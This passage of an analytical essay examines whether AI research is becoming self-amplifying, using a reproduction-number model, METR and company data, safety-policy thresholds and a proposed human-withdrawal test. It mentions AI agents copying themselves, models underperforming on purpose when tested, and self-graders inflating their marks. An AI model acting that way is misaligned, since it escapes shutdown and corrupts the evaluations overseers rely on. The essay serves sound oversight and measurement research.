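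Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the actual productivity gain was at most about 9% per point. Staff at Anthropic had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. A fourfold rise over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. Multiplying that 9% gain by 6.5 gives a reproduction number of roughly 0.6. They thought the staff had probably overestimated their gains, which would make the true reproduction number lower.

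However, 9% is an average over a period when AI's contribution was rising, so the latest points were probably worth more than the earliest. Some of the other inputs were also out of date. The efficiency figure came from a 2024 study, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The paper's second way to estimate the elasticity is to multiply the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI models by γ, which measures how far a better model can replace more copies of a weaker one. Older studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running models to reach the threshold. No one has published the share that companies actually spend.

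Acceleration may also stall if AI improves only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing. If AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Improving that process further can save at most another 0.5 units, so progress nearly stops until AI can improve the other one. Cunningham and colleagues called acceleration that stalls in this way a growth spurt.

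Computing power can become part of the feedback if better models bring in more revenue and the company spends it on chips for further research. Cunningham and colleagues added such loops to their model but didn't estimate their strength. If they are strong, acceleration could become self-sustaining even though the research loop alone is too weak to sustain it.

### Evidence that research is speeding up

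Evidence published two months later suggests that AI's contribution has grown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied research at Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

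The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. The group had thought this very unlikely to happen so soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

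A doubling of the pace does not show that R is above 1. Before AI helped much, companies kept progress steady by adding staff and chips just fast enough to offset the hardening of research. Suppose they continue to add them at the same rate, and that R is constant and below 1. It follows from Burtsev's equation that the pace of progress rises to

1/(1 − R)

times its old level and then stays there. Each gain leads to another R times as large, and the total is 1 + R + R² + …. If R is 0.5, the pace doubles. A speed-up of 1.7 times corresponds to an R of about 0.4. If R is above 1, the pace has no level at which to settle and keeps rising until research hardens enough to stop it. A doubling observed over one year fits either case.

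A more informative question is whether each improvement in AI helps research more than the last. Lifland and colleagues argued that it does, because the boost to research from each point on the capabilities index has been growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also noted that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a 12-fold boost, up from the fourfold boost that Cunningham and colleagues used. At 15% per point, a threefold rise takes about eight points. But research needs computing for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, as Cotra assumed for a rough calculation, tripling labour raises research output only by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The elasticity would then exceed the threshold only if Anthropic's models had gained fewer than about four points between the two reports. The fourfold and 12-fold estimates are both staff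 members' impressions of their own productivity, so they are weak evidence either way.

Cotra also pointed out that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain a doubled pace of research, because faster research uses up easy discoveries sooner. A growing contribution therefore does not by itself show that research has become self-amplifying.

Anthropic's speed-up, a doubling in late 2025, might come from a one-off benefit that OpenAI got earlier, rather than from AI's help with research. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling that year, when the company introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, linked that acceleration to several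 simultaneous changes, including heavier use of reinforcement learning. METR had internal evidence for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI, but outsiders can't check whether that evidence rules this explanation out.

Data from OpenAI show a sharper change. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, calculates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

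The factor of seven exaggerates how much overall progress has accelerated, because the earlier rate was unusually low. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In between, the company's models improved mainly through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not reflect that stage at all (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

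The recent fall in loss may not come from AI's help either. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another pseudonymous commenter suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. In Burtsev's terms, that would be a burst of baseline progress with no change in R, and it would also produce a sudden bend in the curve like the one in the data. AI is probably speeding up research at both companies, but neither set of figures shows that the research has begun to amplify itself.

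### Telling gain from hardening

The pace of progress depends on both gain and hardening. If progress speeds up, AI may be helping more, or researchers may have found an area where discoveries are still easy. To calculate R, we have to measure gain and hardening separately.

An experiment could estimate χa and σ separately by changing one thing at a time. A company could randomly assign research teams either its new model or the previous one, give them equal computing power, and count the improvements each team contributes to the next model. The difference would reflect χa. To estimate σ, the company could have similar teams use the same older model to improve first an early system and then a recent one. If they achieved much less with the recent system, research would have become harder. Cunningham and colleagues recommended a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises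 productivity.

Both theories also make simplifications that could change the answer. Each treats research capability as a single number, although a model may be excellent at making code run faster and poor at choosing what to investigate. Cunningham and colleagues noted that progress might therefore accelerate in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while other abilities lag. They also cited evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. If so, better algorithms would achieve less without more computing power, and the condition they tested, which holds computing power fixed, would be harder to meet than their estimate implies.

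### Amplification without autonomy

The word "closure" has now had several meanings. In biology, closure of constraints means that a system's structures maintain one another. NASA's group used closure for the extent to which a factory can make its own parts. Burtsev's term is especially confusing because followers of Maturana and Varela also speak of "operational closure", by which they mean a network of processes that depend on each other. Burtsev's χ measures only how much of AI's potential benefit to research reaches the next model. Two examples show how far apart these ideas are:

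| Meaning of closure | Two robots that repair each other with parts from a store | A laboratory whose staff quickly test and adopt AI's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of constraints | yes | not for the models alone |
| NASA's closure | low, because the parts come from outside | low, because the chips come from outside |
| Burtsev's χ | zero, because the robots do no research | can be close to 1 |

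People can therefore take part at every step while χ is high. Burtsev also pointed out that χ can be low in a highly autonomous system if its work fails evaluation or never makes it into a successor. Removing people from a process raises χ only if they were holding back useful improvements, and could lower it if they were catching mistakes.

Sceptics of runaway self-improvement often assume that it requires independence from people. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) described the goal as a system that keeps improving without continuing human intervention, using only computing, power and data. He compared this to the unsolved problem of building a living cell from its chemical components, where reactions that work separately may fail when combined. He also expected people to keep supplying the new ideas behind major improvements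 in AI.

Klainerman could be right about all of this and R could still be above 1. Suppose people come up with every important idea, and AI makes each idea easier to test. If each improvement in AI makes testing enough easier to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, progress amplifies itself with people still fully involved. His view does imply a limit on how long this lasts. If only people can find fundamentally new methods, and AI doesn't help them do so, amplification will fade as research approaches the limits of the existing methods.

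Amplification doesn't require agents either. Suppose a program only ranks possible training settings, as a route planner ranks routes. Engineers read the list, choose a setting and train the next version of the program. The program is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and people restart the loop each time. But if each version's rankings speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down, R is above 1. Conversely, a coding agent that adapts its plans to their effects can work in a laboratory where R is 0.3. Making a system more agentic may raise a or χ, or shorten the development cycle, but these changes can also happen without making it more agentic.

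If people who remain in the process hold every new model for three months of review and then release it unchanged, they lengthen τ, which slows amplification without changing R. Rejecting some of the improvements lowers χ, which can bring R below 1.

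## Can these criteria serve as warning signs of runaway self-improvement?

Holding back a new model, or rejecting some of its improvements, helps only if people act before the improvements have outrun them. They need a warning sign. Self-improvement becomes runaway when gains amplify from one model to the next and people can no longer check or stop the process in time. A good warning sign of this meets four requirements:

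1. People can observe it, ideally including people outside the company.
2. It changes early enough for them to act.
3. Neither a company nor a model can easily fake it.
4. It tracks the danger, and not something that merely tends to accompany it.

The share of a company's code that AI writes fails the last two. It is easy to observe and it rose early, but it depends on what the company counts. Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that the share is 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code, while the company's figure for code merged into production is more than 80%. The share could also reach 100% in a laboratory where engineers still make every important decision.

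### Five candidates

Theories of self-reproduction and self-maintenance suggest five possible signs.

| Candidate | Observable? | Early enough? | Hard to fake? | Tracks the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI can copy itself | yes | far too early | no | no |
| It can build a working successor | yes, at a high cost | depends on the standard | fairly | partly |
| It can do without human inputs | inside the company | yes, if tested in advance | partly | loss of control, not speed |
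| It is autonomous in the biological sense | yes | no | yes | a later danger |
| Its reproduction number is above 1 | only by estimate | in principle | partly | speed, not loss of control |

Pan and colleagues found in 2024 that some AI agents could already copy themselves. Because this ability has been present for two years, detecting it doesn't help anyone decide when to act. Developers still have good reason to test for it, because a model that had copied itself onto computers outside the company would be hard to shut down. But making an exact copy doesn't improve the model, and a model could fail the test on purpose.

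Building a working successor is too easy a standard to serve as a warning sign by itself, since Hintze's model with 1.2 million weights meets it and is harmless. The standard becomes meaningful only if the successor must be at least as capable as its parent. Testing a leading model for this takes a full training run, and if the model passed, the event the test was meant to warn of would already have happened.

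Developers therefore test parts of the job. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautioned that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests another part of the job by scoring only the training data that agents write and keeping the rest of the improvement loop fixed. Such tests give earlier warning than a full training run, but a model could excel at all of them and still choose the wrong problem to work on.

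Biological autonomy would come too late to warn of runaway self-improvement, because a company could automate all its research while people still ran the chip factories and power stations. It is relevant to whether people could still stop an AI system by cutting off its supplies.

The recursive reproduction number, R, tracks amplification by definition, but it's hard to observe when it matters most. When R is close to 1, Burtsev's equations give the rate at which a small lead grows as approximately

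λ ≈ vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ),

where v is the speed of progress, σ is the rate at which research gets harder, and τ is the length of a development cycle. Suppose that a cycle takes six months and that vσ is 1 per year, which means that hardening alone would shrink a small lead by about 63% in a year. If R is 1.1, the lead grows by about 7% a year. If R is 0.9, it shrinks by about 7%. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied so widely that data of that quality couldn't tell these two cases apart.

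Burtsev concluded that a research system can start to amplify its own gains before anyone sees progress accelerate, so the slope of a benchmark curve isn't enough to show whether runaway self-improvement has begun.

The need for human inputs has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It bears directly on control, but a network of AI systems could run without people and improve slowly or not at all. In the four-step example, a company could also hand the approval of releases to a model in an afternoon, so waiting for the handover would give no warning. But a company can find out in advance whether it *could* do without people, which makes this criterion the most practical of the five candidates. It still needs to be combined with an estimate of R, because gains can also amplify while people take part in every step.

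### Who checks the improvements?

To see whether human inputs are becoming dispensable, we need to know what people do now. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They sorted the methods by what the system improves and by who confirms that a change is an improvement, for which they distinguished three levels:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person reviews each change.
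- Human-on-the-loop: an automatic signal, such as a set of software tests, selects the improvements, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy.
- Closed loop: the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

Nearly all the papers belong to the middle level, whether they cover systems that improve while in use (393 papers), systems that help to train themselves (340), better evaluators (318) or automated research (139). Closed loops are rare in every category. Chen and colleagues considered closed loops most consequential when the system also rewrites its own definition of "better". For example, a model that grades its own answers could raise its marks by grading more leniently.

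Research has not moved steadily towards closed loops. After experiments showed that models often can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, developers connected them to external checks such as running code or looking up facts. Chen and colleagues called this "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". The number of closed loops is therefore a poor measure of how fast AI is improving.

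Whether people can leave a self-improvement loop seems to depend on whether a machine can check the result. Chen and colleagues found that the strongest improvements came from systems with the most reliable checks, such as formal proof checkers, and the weakest from systems that judged themselves. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 self-improving systems, 31 of which worked towards a target that a machine can check, such as a numerical answer. Robots often lack such a target. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) surveyed 56 self-improvement loops for robots and self-driving cars. In several of the loops for robots that handle objects, people still judge whether an attempt succeeded.

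The survey can't serve as a warning system, however. A single annotator classified a sample of papers with the help of keyword rules. More seriously, Chen and colleagues could see only the work that leading companies published. The closed loops that matter most would probably arise inside those companies, so they would appear in a survey of papers late or not at all.

### What people still supply

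Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

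This figure and Anthropic's could both be true of the same company, though they may look very different. If AI wrote 80 of 100 equally sized code changes and people steered or contributed to 88, at least 68 would involve both. We can't tell from either figure what would happen if the people stopped, because "steering" might mean redesigning a change or typing a one-line request, and the loss would be very different in each case.

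Data from Anthropic come closer to measuring what people add. Anthropic examined 129 moments in research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them suggest the next step. Another Claude model, with access to the session's outcome, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

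These moments favour the model because Anthropic picked ones where the researcher had made a mistake. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Replacing researchers with the model would help at some moments and hurt at others. The net effect depends on how often each kind occurs and how serious the errors are, and Anthropic's figures don't include either.

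Evaluation is also difficult to hand over to models. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In routine code review, Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human reviewers had missed those bugs, so the tool is a valuable addition to human review. But the result doesn't show that Claude could replace human reviewers, because Anthropic did not report how many bugs Claude would miss that people catch.

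| Input | What people supply now | Can one laboratory test withdrawing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | most goals, and the choice of which problems matter | yes |
| Evaluation | tests, audits and decisions about releases | yes |
| Chips | factories, their equipment and the staff who run them | no |
| Power | power stations, grids and their maintenance | no |
| Money | investment and payments from customers | no |

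A laboratory can't test the last three on its own because whole industries supply them. Anthropic listed chip production and power grid expansion among the things that might limit AI progress even if models became able to do all the research.

### Measuring abilities and measuring effects

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. In simplified form,

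probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. To illustrate with b = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person about 7 hours, but at only 20% of those that take 108 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. As a warning sign, the time horizon is easy to observe and changes early, but it measures an ability that accompanies the danger rather than the danger itself. A company whose models can do a week's work alone might still use them mainly to fix bugs.

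Such measures are also failing just as they become important. Kinniment and colleagues warned in their title that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated. Models score near the maximum on saturated tests, so a slightly better model and a vastly better one get the same score. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before.

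Burtsev noted that existing evaluations don't measure how a better model changes the productivity of later research. He pointed to proposals for measuring automation across an organisation by tracking how widely staff adopt AI, how researchers spend their time, and how AI assistance affects later progress. For example, if researchers stopped writing code but spent the saved hours reviewing it, a record of their time would show that the bottleneck had moved to review. Chen and colleagues found little research of this kind, and said the field's "most underpopulated niche" was measurement good enough for governance.

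METR's 11-week study of Anthropic comes closest so far to a measurement of this kind. According to Lorica, a small team reviewed data on model performance, computing and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The study also revealed that publishing all the data from any such measurement could speed up the process it is meant to monitor. METR reported that Anthropic described its redactions as removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The details that best show how AI speeds up research are often the ones that would help a competitor speed up its own. Giving only trusted evaluators access to the data avoids this problem, but everyone else then has to rely on their judgement.

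### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have written policies that say which abilities would require stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also set conditions for halting their development plans. The thresholds for AI research resemble some of the five candidates:

| Policy | Threshold | Closest criterion |
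|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | reproduction number, but measures only pace |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | reproduction number, but measures only pace |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | withdrawal of human inputs |
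| OpenAI, "high" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | gain from AI, one component of the reproduction number |
| OpenAI, "critical" | AI does research better than human scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | building a successor, or pace |

The thresholds described here come from Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework. None of them concerns copying or biological autonomy.

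Anthropic's threshold has changed over time. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the October 2024 version, under which a model could also cross the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", which is a withdrawal criterion for a single job. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that the phrase about compressing two years into one refers to progress in AI's overall capabilities, not to researchers' productivity.

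The clarification makes a large difference because, on Cotra's rough assumption about labour and computing, doubling researchers' productivity would raise research output only about 1.4 times. Doubling output would take a fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of that size in March 2026, so whether the company was near its threshold depended on how much they had overestimated the gain.

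Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for acceleration and automation because either could increase some of the risks by itself. Its report on an earlier model gave this reason, though it said the two would probably appear together. This matches the difference between amplification and control. In April 2026, Google DeepMind also introduced tracked capability levels in some areas. These trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI took a similar precaution by pairing two signs in its "critical" threshold. The superhuman researcher is a leading indicator, and the faster generation is a lagging indicator that has to last several months.

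Thresholds based on pace track the danger more closely than test scores do, but the pace can double while R is well below 1, and people can confirm the doubling only after it has happened. For example, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

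In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That was nearly four months later, long enough for time horizons to double at the rate that Kinniment and colleagues measured. The threshold gives little early warning if outsiders can confirm that it was crossed only after a doubling.

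Companies also interpret their own thresholds. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, rated the risk from automated research as very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expected companies to act if a model was obviously dangerous but had not technically crossed the threshold. If he's right, the thresholds mainly prompt companies to make a judgement, and their value depends on who makes it.

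### Waiting, and what to measure

A warning sign is useful only if it leads to action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training.

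In Burtsev's model, such a wait slows amplification without stopping it. Suppose R is 1.5 and a cycle takes four months. A small lead can then grow by at most a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4, in a year. Adding 75 days lengthens the cycle to about six and a half months and lowers the limit to about 2.1. The wait mainly helps by giving evaluators time to find faults before a new model influences its successor. Unlike a threshold based on pace, it doesn't require anyone to prove that research has accelerated.

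It does require a definition of "much stronger". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested a yardstick for a related purpose on 30 November 2026. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that a model predicting text is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely continuations. It is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

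perplexity = e^loss,

if the loss is the average per fragment of text, in natural logarithms. A fall of 0.1 in the loss lowers perplexity by about 10%.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is especially damaging, because a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models by shifting computing power to reinforcement learning, without breaking the limit.

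Perplexity also measures how good a model is, not whether its gains amplify, and amplification can begin at any level of capability. If companies could measure capability well, a limit on it could restrain runaway improvement at whatever level it began, but wouldn't show that it had begun.

### A withdrawal test

A laboratory could test directly how much it still needs people for direction and evaluation. It would set up 40 small research projects to build a better small model, all with the same starting model, computing budget, AI assistants and three-month deadline. It would randomly assign 10 projects to each of four arrangements, in which either staff or AI agents choose the experiments, and either staff or AI agents decide which changes to keep. Independent testers would then score the resulting models on problems that neither the staff nor the agents had seen. The invented results below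 show what the laboratory might learn.

| Who chooses experiments | Who decides what to keep | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| staff | staff | 10 points |
| AI | staff | 8 points |
| staff | AI | 9 points |
| AI | AI | 3 points |

Withdrawing people from only one role here leaves 80% or 90% of the improvement, depending on the role. If the two losses were independent, withdrawing people from both roles would leave 72% (0.8 × 0.9), but only 30% remains because staff in each role had been catching the mistakes the AI made in the other. A company that withdrew people from one role at a time would not notice how much it depended on them until it made the second change.

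The laboratory would repeat the test with each new generation of models. If the share of improvement that remains without people rose from 30% to 50% and then to 80%, the laboratory would learn, before removing its researchers, that it was becoming able to do without them. It could commit in advance to a response, such as calling in outside evaluators once the share passed 60%.

Lifland and other forecasters at the AI Futures Project use a similar but weaker criterion. They say AI reaches the level of a superhuman researcher roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. People could still matter a great deal at that point. If people alone made 4 units of progress, AI alone 5 and both together 10, the company would prefer AI to people, but dismissing the people would still halve its progress.

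Anthropic has already run something like a withdrawal test, and the result shows how easily such a test could mislead. In April 2026, it gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

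People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for this experiment, so the agents replaced them only in the work in between. The agents also had far more working hours than the two researchers. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. A test on small models could therefore give the same false alarm as these figures, which seem to imply that people had become unnecessary.

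Other errors would make people seem more dispensable than they are. Bad choices of direction may take longer than three months to show. If projects without staff fell behind by 5% in each generation, the difference would be hard to detect after one generation, but after ten their quality would be only about 60% of that of projects with staff. A judge from the same family as the model may also share its blind spots. Anthropic used a Claude judge to measure how often Claude's coding sessions succeeded, which is reasonable for tracking a trend but would be risky here. Judges outside the loop, as in *Keep or Roll Back?*, reduce this risk only while the system being tested can't learn what they reward.

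False reassurance is the more dangerous error. A model might do poor work on purpose if it recognised the test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon already considers deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a withdrawal test would need similar checks. A company could also keep itself below a threshold by requiring a human signature on every change. Testers could check whether the signatures matter by secretly adding faulty changes and counting how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers approve nearly all of them, the company has already lost most of the protection human review was supposed to provide.

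The test is itself risky, because a laboratory that runs it has to build and practise the arrangement it wants to be warned about. It should therefore keep the models small, limit their computing power, isolate them from the systems that train its main models, and delete the tools for running without staff afterwards. The laboratory would then have to rebuild those tools for the next generation of models, and a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to use them.
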